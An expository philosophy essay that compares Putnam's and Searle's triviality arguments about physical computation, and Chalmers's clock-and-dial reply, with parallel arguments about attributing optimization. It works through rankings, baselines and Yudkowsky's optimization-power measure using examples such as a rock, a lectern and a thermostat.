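# Where the parallel between implementing a computation and optimizing for a goal breaks down

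## The two triviality arguments and what each attribution needs

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. A pocket calculator implements a procedure for adding numbers, while a rock, on the ordinary view, implements nothing. Optimization is a looser term. Roughly, a system optimizes for something when it tends to end up in some outcomes rather than others, as a thermostat tends to bring a room to twenty degrees. Claims of both kinds face an argument that they are trivial. Anyone who can label the states of an object however they like can match almost any object to almost any computation. Similarly, whatever an object does will count as the best outcome open to it if we can choose the ranking freely. If a claim that something computes or optimizes rests only on such a choice of labels or ranking, we learn nothing about the thing from it.

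The two triviality arguments look similar, but the one about optimization also needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, a baseline that fixes how surprising a result is, and a direction in time. These additions might make the argument easier or harder to answer. Seven systems are enough to find out which: a rock, a clock with a dial, a ball in a valley, a capped bottle, a run of coin tosses, a shopper choosing fruit, and a pair of noughts-and-crosses players.

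The argument about computation is the better studied of the two, and philosophers have not settled it. In *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of a recent book on the problem, Kersten (2026) begins by observing that laptops and brains seem to compute while buckets of water and solar systems do not, and adds that this distinction is harder to justify than one would expect.

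### The simple mapping account

The trouble starts with the most natural account of implementation, which Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s and which later acquired the name "simple mapping account". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets it out, a physical system performs a computation just in case two clauses hold:

1. There is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states that the computation defines.
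2. The physical transitions mirror the computational ones. If the computation goes from state s₁ to state s₂, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps onto s₁, it goes next into one that maps onto s₂.

In physics, a system usually has uncountably many states, while a computation has at most countably many, so anyone constructing the mapping in the first clause must first group physical states together. *Computation in Context* (2024) includes this grouping in its definition, which has three parts: a grouping of microscopic states into types, a function from types to formal states, and matching transitions.

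A circuit whose voltage alternates between about 4 and about 7 volts implements an abstract machine that alternates between 0 and 1 if we map the voltages near 4 to 0 and those near 7 to 1. That seems right, but the account doesn't require physical states mapped to the same value to be similar. A rock that warms in the sun one degree at a time therefore implements the same machine if we map its even-numbered temperatures to 0 and its odd-numbered ones to 1.

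In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table fixing which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, notes that Putnam offered this as a theorem with a detailed proof. The proof cuts the system's history into stages and labels them to match the automaton's states. The full result covers only automata without inputs or outputs. For cases where inputs and outputs must also match, Putnam drew the weaker conclusion that a system implements all of the infinitely many automata that give the right output for the input.

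John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 2002), the text of his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running every program, including any program that the brain runs. He repeated the argument in a 1992 book.

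Many people who think the mind is computational accept what David Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis, that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. *Computation, implementation, cognition*, by Shagrir, presents the triviality result as a threat to this thesis. If a rock implements every automaton, and some automaton suffices for a mind, then the rock has a mind. One can accept that minds are everywhere or give up the thesis, and Putnam took his result to show that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. Searle wanted to know whether brains are in fact computers, in the way that hearts are pumps. Learning that they are computers in the sense in which the liver and the state of Kansas are too doesn't answer his question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the result matters to computer science as well. Some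 kinds of abstract machine can compute more than others, and that difference would mean nothing for physical machines if every object implemented all of them.

Chalmers thinks that Putnam's argument fails, and most of the replies since have tightened one of the two clauses.

### The same move with goals

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), states the parallel argument on its wiki page *Defining optimization*. Any system can be described as optimizing for the exact outcome it reached, because we can always choose a ranking that places its final state above all others. By this argument, a cup that fell off a table and broke was optimizing for that exact arrangement of shards.

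Dovetail compares this with the familiar fact that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function, an assignment of numbers to options. The group does not regard the argument as a serious challenge to definitions of optimization, but it holds that a good definition has to resolve it. That attitude may well be right, but it does not yet answer the argument, since Dovetail also acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

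Dovetail's *Optimization* provisionally defines an optimizing system as one "whose trajectory is going up a given state ordering". The difficulty comes from the word "given", because the definition doesn't limit who gives the ordering or when, and doesn't require the system to contain it in any form. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a post from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, gives the example of a container with one kind of gas molecule in one half and another kind in the other. If we rank the states of the gas by entropy, with higher entropy counting as better, the gas moves up the ranking as it mixes, though no part of it is doing the optimizing.

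Putnam claims that every system implements every finite automaton. The bare optimization argument supports a much weaker claim, that every system optimizes for something. Suppose the stone could end up in any of eight places. There are 40,320 ways to rank those places without ties, and the ditch, where the stone landed, comes first in 5,040 of them, or one in eight. But if someone has already fixed a ranking with the hilltop first, no reinterpretation will make the ditch the best outcome. Formal states are less constrained, because 0 and 1 have no content apart from their place in the machine, so any group of physical states can take either label.

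The bare optimization argument is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls limited pancomputationalism. On this view, every physical system performs one computation or a few, and the system's objective properties determine which. Saying that a system performs a particular computation is still informative, because different systems generally perform different ones. The bare optimization argument also assigns different goals to different systems, but its attributions are empty because each goal is copied from the system's history. Someone who hears that the stone was optimizing for the ditch learns only where the stone went.

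### Optimization power

A ranking has no units, so it cannot show how *much* a system has optimized. The usual remedy comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks for two inputs, a preference ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes; for a finite set of outcomes the measure can be a simple count. Find the share of the space that ranks at least as high as the outcome reached. Then take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share:

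$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

The probability P comes from the baseline, which is the distribution over outcomes expected without any optimization. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. If the ranking is reversed but the system and its outcome stay the same, the score drops to about 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight outcomes now rank at least as high.

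The triviality argument is that if we rank whichever outcome occurred above all the others, the score is always 3 bits. An eight-sided die then gets the same maximum score as a champion at a game with eight possible outcomes.

Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised one would be by the outcome if no optimization process were present, and he concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for one. A commenter under his post objected that this repeats a known mistake about p-values. Suppose an outcome scores 10 bits, meaning that the chance of doing at least as well without optimization is 1 in 1,024. If any optimizer that might have been present would have reached at least 100 bits, a score of 10 is evidence *against* an optimizer. The objection seems correct. The formula measures how small a target the system hit, under a stated ordering and baseline. Whether the ordering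 has anything to do with how the system works is a separate question, which Yudkowsky raised himself when he asked how one knows, if thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, that no mind wanted that very string.

### Four parts against three

Here are the parts of each claim side by side.

| | Implementation | Optimization attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What the describer divides up | Physical states, in groups | Possible results, as a set of outcomes |
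| What the describer assigns | A mapping from groups to formal states | A preference ordering |
| What the system has to do | Pass from group to group as the formal steps require | End up high in the ordering |
| What the result has to beat | Nothing | A baseline |
| When | Any period in which the transitions match | A time span, with the end better than the start |

The grouping and the set of outcomes are nearly the same kind of thing. The mapping and the ordering play the same role in the two triviality arguments, since the describer adjusts each until the claim comes out true. The baseline has no counterpart in an implementation attribution. Both attributions involve a period of time. In the definition that Chalmers reconstructs from Putnam's discussion, a system implements an automaton "in a given time-period", and no moment in that period is more important than another, whereas an optimization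 attribution treats the end of the period differently from the beginning.

The claim with more parts might be easier to rescue from triviality, because each part can turn out wrong. Suppose someone predicts, before a stone rolls, that within a minute it will come to rest lower than nine in ten of the places where it might have settled on that hillside. The prediction fails if the stone lodges against a root near the top, if it takes an hour to come to rest, or if the hillside is mostly ditch, so that nearly any resting place is as low. Because its ordering, baseline and deadline are all fixed in advance, the prediction is quite informative about the stone.

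But each part is also one more thing for the describer to choose, and a describer who chooses after the event can use all of these choices. For example, a ball thrown into the air optimizes for height if the time span ends at the top of the arc, and for lowness if it starts there. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* treats the end time as a free parameter and considers the obvious ways to remove it. One could wait until the system settles down, but then someone must choose a test for having settled. Averaging over the whole path is impossible because an ordering supplies no numbers to average. One could require that the state never gets worse, but that excludes every system that loses a little ground now to gain more later, including many of the systems that people most want to call optimizers.

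The choice of baseline leaves at least as much room. The same post describes two agents. The gambler reaches the best outcome half the time and the third best the other half, while the steady agent reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering of outcomes alone doesn't settle which agent optimizes more, but a baseline does, because it converts ranks into bits, which can be averaged. With eight equally likely outcomes, the gambler averages about 2.21 bits and the steady agent 1.99, so the gambler optimizes more. The result reverses under a different baseline, even if the agents' behaviour and the ordering stay the same. If the best, second-best and fourth-best outcomes each have a probability of 1/8, the third best has 1/2, and the other four share the remaining 1/8, then the third-best outcome is worth less than half a bit, because the baseline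 does at least as well three-quarters of the time. The gambler's average falls to about 1.71 bits, while the steady agent's stays at about 1.98.

So which argument is easier to answer depends on whether anything other than the describer's convenience fixes each part, not on how many parts there are. Implementation has fewer parts, but one of them is a grouping over uncountably many physical states, which alone allows enormous freedom. The baseline that optimization needs would be a real constraint if the system's physics fixed it, but if the describer chooses it, it adds a freedom that implementation does not have.

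### What would count as defusing

Defusing a triviality argument means answering it with a condition that makes most of the attributions in question false. "Easier to defuse" could mean several things, and it helps to distinguish three of them, with a test for each.

The exclusion test measures how many of the unwanted attributions the repair excludes. A condition can look strict and still exclude very few. For example, Chalmers' first repair to Putnam's definition required the right transitions to hold even for states that the system never enters. He then proved that any object containing a clock and a dial still meets this requirement for every automaton without inputs.

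A repair passes the independence test if it rests on facts about the system alone, not on somebody's interests or conventions. The test comes from Searle, who granted that a tighter definition of computation would stop his wall from running WordStar. He mentioned several ways to tighten it, including requiring causal relations among the program's states, but thought none of them helped, because a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone who assigns it that role. So he expected repairs to pass the exclusion test and still fail the independence test. Chalmers applies a similar standard in rejecting a popular reply to Putnam, that the groups of states in the proof are unnatural. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groups, and the reply needs one if having a mind is an objective matter.

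It is not clear in advance whether optimization passes this test. Searle contrasted computers with carburettors and thermostats, which people define by their physical effects. A room at twenty degrees is clearly a physical effect, which favours optimization. But the ranking of twenty degrees above fifteen is not a feature of the air in the room, just as 0 and 1 are not features of a voltage. An optimization attribution passes only if something in the system's behaviour determines the ranking.

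The prediction test is whether the attributions that survive the repair help predict what the system will do. Yudkowsky proposed a criterion of this kind. If someone tells you what a mind wants and how powerful it is, that message should shorten your description of later events by more than its own length. Otherwise, treating the thing as an optimizer has no predictive benefit. "The stone was optimizing for this ditch" fails badly, since specifying the ditch takes as long as reporting where the stone stopped, and the next stone may go somewhere else. A similar criterion has been proposed for computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of restrictions on mappings includes Millhouse's 2019 proposal to prefer mappings that need only a short program to get from the physical description to the computational one.

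A repair can do well on one test and badly on another. A rule that counts only goals somebody cares about would exclude nearly every ranking of the places a stone might lie, but it would fail the independence test. Yudkowsky's full proposal is not meant to pass that test. Besides the saving in message length, he requires that there be no better description of the system that leaves out optimization, a requirement he calls epistemic more than physical. He says a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human being as wanting anything, because it could model the regularities of the brain like the moving parts of a machine. Someone who wants optimization to be a fact about the world will regard this as giving up, but it may be all that someone needs to predict what the system will do next.

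## A rock: labelling its states and ranking them

Putnam's theorem covers every ordinary open system, but the proof needs only one object and a few minutes. As Chalmers retells it, the object is a rock, the time runs from 12:00 to 12:07, and the automaton has two states, A and B, each followed by the other. To implement that automaton, the rock has to go through the sequence ABABABA, one letter a minute. Putnam gets it to do so in four steps:

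1. Divide the seven minutes into seven one-minute intervals. Each interval includes its first instant and excludes its last, so no instant belongs to two of them.
2. Collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. A maximal state is a complete specification of the rock's physical condition. Do the same for the other minutes to get s₂ to s₇, the "interval states".
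3. Join s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ into one larger state, a. The rock is in a whenever it is in any of the four. Join s₂, s₄ and s₆ into b in the same way.
4. Map a to A and b to B.

Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which the mapping turns into ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. For example, if A leads to B, B to C, and C to itself, we map s₁ to A, s₂ to B, and s₃ through s₇ to C.

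Some critics object that Putnam's states change with time. Chalmers thinks this misreads the proof, which uses time only to pick out the states. Once defined, s₁ is a fixed set of physical conditions, so a rock that entered one of them next year would be in s₁ again.

The proof therefore needs Putnam's Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which holds that an ordinary system is in different maximal states at different times. Suppose the rock were in the same condition halfway through the first minute and again halfway through the second. That condition would belong to both s₁ and s₂, so the mapping would have to label it both a and b. Putnam argues that this never happens, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock reaches every such system and leaves it slightly different from one moment to the next. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument, though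 he notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system repeat itself. Even then, he says, it would be a strong result that every *noncyclic* system implements every automaton of this kind.

Putnam also wanted to show that being in state a *causes* the rock to go into state b. He imagined a mathematically omniscient observer who knows that the rock is in a at some moment and what the conditions are at the rock's boundary. The observer can work out the rock's exact state from these facts and a principle of physical continuity. If it also knows the boundary conditions at later times, it can work out everything the rock does next. Chalmers objects that the observer should not be given the later boundary conditions, since a real implementation would have to go from a to b in other surroundings too.

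### Ranking the same seven minutes

We can rank the interval states as easily as we can label them. We add an eighth state that the rock could have entered but didn't, and assume that all eight are equally likely under the baseline. The counts below are simple arithmetic, not a published result.

Each of the seven visited states can be labelled A or B independently of the others, so relabelling can produce all 2⁷ = 128 sequences of seven letters. Putnam needs fewer, because in a machine with only two states and no inputs, each letter always has the same successor. Only six of the 128 sequences obey that rule: ABABABA, BABABAB, ABBBBBB, BAAAAAA, and the two in which the letter never changes. A sequence like AABABBA, where the first A is followed by another A and the second by a B, requires a machine with more than two states, some of which share a letter.

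As with the stone in the ditch, 5,040 of the 40,320 rankings without ties put the final state, here s₇, first, and the rock scores the maximum of 3 bits on each of them. If we require the rock's state to rise in the ranking at every step, the seven visited states must be ranked in the order the rock visited them, with the latest highest. The eighth state can go below all of them, above all of them, or into one of the six gaps between them, so only eight rankings qualify, or one in 5,040. The rock scores 3 bits on seven of these. On the other, the unvisited state comes first and the rock scores 2 bits.

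These small fractions don't prevent triviality, because a describer who is free to choose needs only one labelling or ranking that works, and for this rock there always is one. Only two of the 256 ways to assign letters to all eight states give ABABABA, but that doesn't weaken Putnam's argument.

The rankings that rise throughout are also fairly obviously fitted to the rock's trajectory. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of Dovetail's wiki, treats time as a second ordering alongside the ordering of states, because a definition of optimization needs only the order of moments in time. A system then optimizes when the two orderings match along its trajectory. For the rock they match because we copied the ranking from the order in time, and writing down the ranking takes about as long as writing down the rock's timetable.

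### Why a ranking cannot loop

Dovetail names two key properties of an ordering. For any two different elements, one is greater than the other. The relation is also transitive, so if s₃ ranks above s₂ and s₂ above s₁, then s₃ ranks above s₁. A strict ranking therefore has no loops. If s₂ ranked above s₁ and s₁ above s₂, then s₁ would rank above itself, which is impossible. An automaton can loop, and the one in Putnam's example only loops.

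Suppose instead that the rock's third interval state were the same as its first. The two would have to share a label, leaving 64 of the 128 label sequences possible. ABABABA would still be one of them, because its first and third labels are both A. But no ranking could rise at every step, because s₁ would have to rank both below and above s₂.

Allowing ties helps only a little. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* considers the weaker rule that each state must be no worse than the one before. Under that rule, s₂ must rank at least as high as s₁, and because the rock then returns to s₁, s₁ must rank at least as high as s₂, so the two tie. If a system repeats one loop forever, all the states on the loop must tie, and the system never moves up in the ranking.

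Both constructions therefore need the noncyclical principle, but for different reasons. Putnam needs it to be free to give any stage any label. Without it, a given system would still implement some automata but not others. A lamp that blinks on and off keeps returning to the same states, yet it implements the A–B machine if we label on as A and off as B. The ranking construction needs the principle because a system that returns to an earlier state even once cannot rise throughout, however we rank its states. A strict climb through eight states also ends after at most seven steps, whereas a two-state machine can run forever.

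The basic triviality argument about optimization avoids this problem because it requires only that the final state rank highest. If the blinking lamp goes out for good, we can rank dark above light and ignore its earlier states. Transitivity therefore blocks only a more demanding version of the argument, in which each state must rank above the one before it. Even that version still works for a rock that never repeats a state.

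The principle is about maximal states, however, so rocks may still repeat themselves in some sense that matters.

Coarser states recur often. A rock outdoors warms by day and cools by night, so its temperature, to the nearest degree, returns to its starting value within twenty-four hours. A ranking that places the rock higher at Tuesday's dawn than at Monday's has to separate the two dawns by differences that no thermometer would register. If we allowed only rankings of temperatures in whole degrees, the rock could not keep moving up any ranking throughout the twenty-four hours. If we restricted labels in the same way, the rock could still implement some machines that loop.

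### The rock that prefers to stay put

People often make the argument about optimization by saying that a rock most prefers to stay where it is. If we rank its present place above seven others, and all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the rock scores 3 bits of optimization without doing anything.

*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, requires more of an optimizing system than a favourable ranking of its states. The system must tend to evolve towards a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continue to do so when something disturbs it. In the discussion below the essay, Flint worried that a definition based on preference orderings would count every system as an optimizing system, since some ordering always fits. A commenter doubted this and described a box with a rock in it, in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens, and nothing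 happens if the rock is moved outside the box either. The commenter could not see how to describe this as an optimizing system, except trivially, with a constant utility function, which makes every state equally good.

The commenter was right that only a constant utility function will work. A rock stays wherever someone puts it, so it can end up anywhere. For it to end up in the best place every time, every place must be equally good. The essay's author agreed, and added that a constant utility function corresponds to a target set that contains every configuration. The target set is then the same size as the basin of attraction, so the degree of optimization should be zero.

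He thought that a definition based on orderings would need an equivalent of this zero, and Yudkowsky's formula supplies one. On a constant ordering, every outcome is at least as good as the one reached, so the probability is 1 and the score is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The formula also helps with a harder case he raised, in which utility is proportional to entropy and thermodynamics would therefore make every physical system an optimizer. He pointed out that this utility function is extremely flat, because the great majority of configurations have high entropy and nearly the same utility. If 99 per cent of the configurations on the baseline share the top rank, a system that reaches one of them scores less than 0.02 bits.

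The zero matters little by itself, because the constant ranking is only one of the 545,835 ways to rank eight places when ties are allowed. The describer of the rock in the box runs into trouble because somebody moves the rock. As long as nobody moves it, the ranking "this place first" fits perfectly and scores 3 bits.

Ranking histories instead of places also gets around the problem raised by moving the rock. Suppose the ranking puts histories in which the rock stays where someone put it above all others. If the rock could be in any of the eight places in each of the next six minutes, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible histories from a given starting place. The rock stays put in only one of them, so on a uniform baseline over histories it scores 18 bits, wherever it starts. That baseline is hard to take seriously because it assumes that rocks move at random, but nothing in the ranking rules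 it out.

Implementation has no built-in zero of this kind. The closest equivalent to a constant ordering is a mapping that sends every physical state to a single formal state, A. Under that mapping, the rock implements a one-state machine in which A is always followed by A. The machine is trivial, but on the simple mapping account the rock implements it fully, because the relation either holds or doesn't and isn't measured against a baseline.

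One could invent a score, such as the base-2 logarithm of the number of formal states the system visits, which would give the one-state machine zero. But Putnam's rock would score well, because a describer can choose an automaton that enters a new state every minute. That gives about 2.8 bits over seven minutes, and dividing the time more finely raises the score further. Moving the rock doesn't help here either, though it did with rankings. If we map "inside the box" to A and "outside the box" to B, the rock stays in whichever state someone puts it in, so it works as a one-bit memory even though it scores zero as an optimizer.

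### Dennett's lectern

A different reply concerns how useful the attribution is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional strategy", in which one treats an object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He then considers the lectern in his lecture room, which could be treated as believing that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wanting above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett admits that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

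The describer can adjust the lectern's beliefs as well as its desires, which gives the lectern one more adjustable part than the rock. If someone carries the lectern into the corridor, it doesn't go back. We can still credit it with the same desire by saying it now believes that the centre of the civilized world is in the corridor. But if we revise its belief after every move, wherever the lectern is counts as the best place, and we have the constant ordering again.

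Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the strategy gives us no new predictive power: we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we tailored its beliefs and desires to fit. The strategy can still be useful for inanimate things. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by making another path more obvious to the lightning. Taken literally, this is no more plausible than the lectern's desire, but the pump's owner can use it to work out how to protect the pump.

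One objection is that predictive power depends on who is predicting. A physicist who could calculate the motion of every particle would predict people no better by treating them as agents, so by this standard people might not count as agents any more than lecterns do. Dennett answers that we can choose whether to treat something as an agent, but how well that would predict its behavior is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he dials to order 500 shares. He says they have missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

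This seems a good answer for people, but the lectern is an odd case because attributing a desire to it is unnecessary yet yields a true prediction. If you told someone who had never seen furniture that the lectern wants to stay where it is, they would learn that it will be there tomorrow. Dennett's standard excludes the lectern because there is so little to predict and a shorter description ("it doesn't move") predicts it equally well.

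Putnam's labels do worse, because they give false predictions. Chrisley points out in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* that, if the theorem is right, knowing that a computational description applies to a system tells us nothing about the system's nature. At 12:07 the rock has just been in a, so the automaton's table puts it in b for the next minute. But b consists of the conditions the rock passed through in its second, fourth and sixth minutes. By the noncyclical principle, which makes the labelling possible, the rock never returns to any of them, so the prediction must be false. We could add the new minute's conditions to b, but only after finding out what they were.

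As a test of predictive value, Dennett's reply works at least as well against Putnam's labels as against the lectern. It is less clear whether it solves the problem of implementation triviality. Dennett can make predictive success part of having a belief because that is his theory of belief. Someone who hopes to explain the mind by the computations a brain implements needs a reason to think that predictive success is also part of implementing a computation. Searle would reply that usefulness to a predictor is the sort of observer's interest he was complaining about.

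The stockbroker example suggests a way to answer that complaint, since many different finger movements would have the same effect on the market. We could replace the rock's exact condition at 12:02 with the one it has at 12:04. Both conditions belong to state a, so if a were a real pattern in Dennett's sense, the rock should still go into b. Putnam's proof gives no reason to expect this, because the rock's surroundings at 12:02 differed from those at 12:04.

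## A clock with a dial: states that did not occur

Putnam's proof covers only what the rock actually did. It doesn't cover what would have happened if someone had swapped the rock's condition at 12:02 for its condition at 12:04. Chalmers objects that the proof needs to cover such cases too. He requires that if the rock were in a, however it got there, it would go into b. It is not enough that b followed every time the rock was actually in a. He calls a claim of this kind a strong conditional and finds that Putnam's rock fails it in two places.

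One failure concerns the steps that the rock did take. If the outside influences that keep the rock from repeating itself had been slightly different, they would have pushed it into a different condition at 12:01, perhaps one that belongs to neither a nor b. So the rock went from a to b only because its surroundings happened to be as they were during those seven minutes.

The other failure concerns steps the rock never took. Suppose the automaton's table has four lines: A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to itself. A run that starts in A never gets to C or D, so Putnam's construction gives those two states no physical counterpart. We could assign them conditions the rock never entered, but we would have no reason to think that C's conditions would lead to D's. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that the rock matches only a trace of the automaton, meaning the list of states from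 a single run. Many automata can have the same trace. If C led to A instead of D, for example, the trace of a run from A would still be ABABABA.

Putnam had already answered a related complaint, that state a causes state b only if b would not have happened without a. On David Lewis's analysis, whether b would have happened without a depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam thought that similarity between worlds was even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his condition covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in state a, as a law of nature would, and doesn't compare worlds for similarity. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, there would be no law of gravity.

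The words "or perhaps most" leave some room for judgement, because someone has to decide which circumstances are too extraordinary to count. A pocket calculator stops adding in a furnace, for example, but we still say it implemented addition before that. This freedom seems much smaller than Putnam's, since no reasonable list of exceptions would make his rock reliable.

### How a clock and a dial meet the condition

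Chalmers then shows that the strong conditionals are easy to satisfy. An object contains a clock, in his sense, if some part of it reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever its surroundings. It contains a dial if a separate part has as many positions as we need and stays in whichever position someone puts it. This dial is more like a knob than a clock face, though marks on a rock would do. Chalmers claims that any system with both parts implements every automaton without inputs.

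Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at tick i and the dial is at position j. Because the dial stays put, [1, j] always leads to [2, j], then to [3, j], and so on. Suppose the dial is in fact at position 1. For the four-line table above, the proof goes like this:

1. Assign [1, 1] to A and follow the table from there. [2, 1] gets B, [3, 1] gets A, and so on along the ticks.
2. C and D have not come up, so assign [1, 2] to C and follow the table again. [2, 2] gets D, as do all later ticks at position 2.
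3. If the table had further unused states, start again at dial position 3, and continue until none are left. The table is finite, so this ends.
4. Group together all the physical states that received the same letter.

Every line of the table now holds as a strong conditional. If someone had turned the dial to position 2 before the first tick, the system would have started in C and gone to D, and this is true even though nobody turned it. The only problem is the last tick, which has no successor. Chalmers avoids it by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks is not especially unrealistic for a continuous system.

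He also thinks that most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial, so the repaired definition excludes hardly anything. He thinks this is because automata without inputs have almost no structure to match. Each starting state begins a single path that never forks and ends in a loop, though two paths may join. He says a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person without being a cognitive system.

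### Inputs and separate parts

When a machine takes inputs, the same state can lead to different next states. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs. A coin leaves it unlocked and a push leaves it locked, whichever state it was in before. A clock with a dial cannot implement this machine, because it goes from [1, 1] to [2, 1] whether it receives a coin or a push. Relabeling the clock's states doesn't help, because [2, 1] would still have to be both locked and unlocked.

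An object that also keeps a record of every input gets around this obstacle, so Chalmers adds a requirement. He defines a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of substates instead of a single symbol. Each substate has its own rule, which determines its next value from the old list and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each substate, and every combination of values must lead to the right transitions. Ten substates with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, most of which may never occur.

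These automata compute nothing that ordinary finite automata can't, but the conditions for implementing them are stricter because their parts must correspond to separate regions of the system. If we could instead define the parts by grouping states of the whole system, "the second part has value 0" could stand for every state of the whole whose label has a 0 in second place. Anything that implemented the plain automaton would then implement the combinatorial one too.

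Chalmers looks for a trick in Putnam's style that would still work. He finds one, but it requires each part to record the state of every part at the previous step. With three parts, the record triples in length at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. The system soon outgrows the known universe. He still thinks such systems should not count as implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, but leaves open how to define that requirement precisely.

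The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores the contents of one "location" wherever there is free space, so that component has no fixed place in the machine. Chalmers considers a looser kind of independence for such cases but doesn't settle on a specific version.

Some philosophers doubt the repair is enough. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that the account is not general enough, leaves some key relations unclear and fails to block the triviality arguments. He also wants an account of implementation in non-mental terms, because cognitive scientists hope to explain minds by the computations that brains carry out, and that explanation would be circular if implementation depended on our beliefs or interests. This is a demanding form of the independence test, and virtual memory seems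 to be a weak point. If components can move about, we need a rule for which movements are legitimate, and a rule we adopt for programmers' convenience would fail Sprevak's requirement.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) calls Chalmers' answer compelling, while *Computation in Context* holds that no reply to Putnam and Searle has clearly won. The second paper proposes that a system implements a computational model only relative to a contextually salient way of regarding it, and that once we fix such a way, there is little reason to expect triviality. This would probably exclude most of the unwanted attributions, but it makes implementation depend on context, which looks like the observer-dependence Searle predicted.

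Shagrir raises a different worry, that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers', allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts something close to this. He expects that a powerful future computer running two suitable programs at once would have two minds, and he says implementation would be vacuous only if every system implemented every combinatorial-state automaton. He seems to be right about triviality, because a description that fits a system is still informative if only three descriptions fit it and millions of others don't. Shagrir's cases matter more for the claim that computation is enough for a mind, which he thinks they undermine.

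### Counting what the condition excludes

Small cases show how strong the condition is. The counts here are again plain arithmetic.

Suppose a device has four physical states and no inputs, and each state has one fixed successor. An automaton with four formal states has 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. The device implements at most 24 of them, because only 24 one-to-one labellings match its states to the formal ones, and each labelling fits a single table. If the device has two inputs and we have already settled which formal inputs they stand for, there are 65,536 tables but still only 24 labellings, so the device implements at most one table in about 2,700.

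The more physical states a device has, the more ways there are to label them. N physical states can be labeled with n formal ones in at most nᴺ ways, while there are nⁿᵏ possible tables with k inputs. If N is smaller than n times k, there are therefore some tables the device can't implement under any labeling. Chalmers' clock and dial avoid this limit because they supply as many physical states as anyone wants. Searle's wall may avoid it too, since Sprevak points out that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, and so has far more states than a small automaton has lines in its table. The counting argument therefore rules out most attributions once someone has fixed how finely to describe the system, but very few otherwise.

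### Climbing from every state

The rankings of the rock's seven minutes had the same fault as Putnam's labels, because they covered only one run. The corresponding fix is to require that the system would move up the ranking from every state it could be in, except resting states, which are states it would stay in.

Many people will find this condition more natural for optimization than for computation. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin in which we block a connection in a currently inactive part of a system. Nothing that happens in the system changes, but some of its strong conditionals become false. Maudlin doubts that this could alter anyone's conscious experience. Similarly, if we cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater on a hot day, the room's temperature takes the same course as before, but the thermostat no longer tends to bring the room to twenty degrees. This isn't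 puzzling, because optimizing for a goal was understood as a tendency from the start.

If a system has finitely many states, each with one fixed successor, then some strict ranking meets the condition exactly when the system's only loops are resting states.

Half of the proof reuses the point from the rock example that a strict ranking has no loops. The condition now also covers loops that the system never enters, so one such loop is enough to rule out every ranking.

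For the other half, suppose that the only loops are resting states. There are finitely many states, so a path of successors from any state must eventually repeat one, and it can do so only by coming to rest. Let d(x) be the number of steps from x to rest, and rank states with a smaller d higher, breaking ties in any way. Each step from a state that is not at rest reduces d by one, so it leads to a state that ranks higher, as required.

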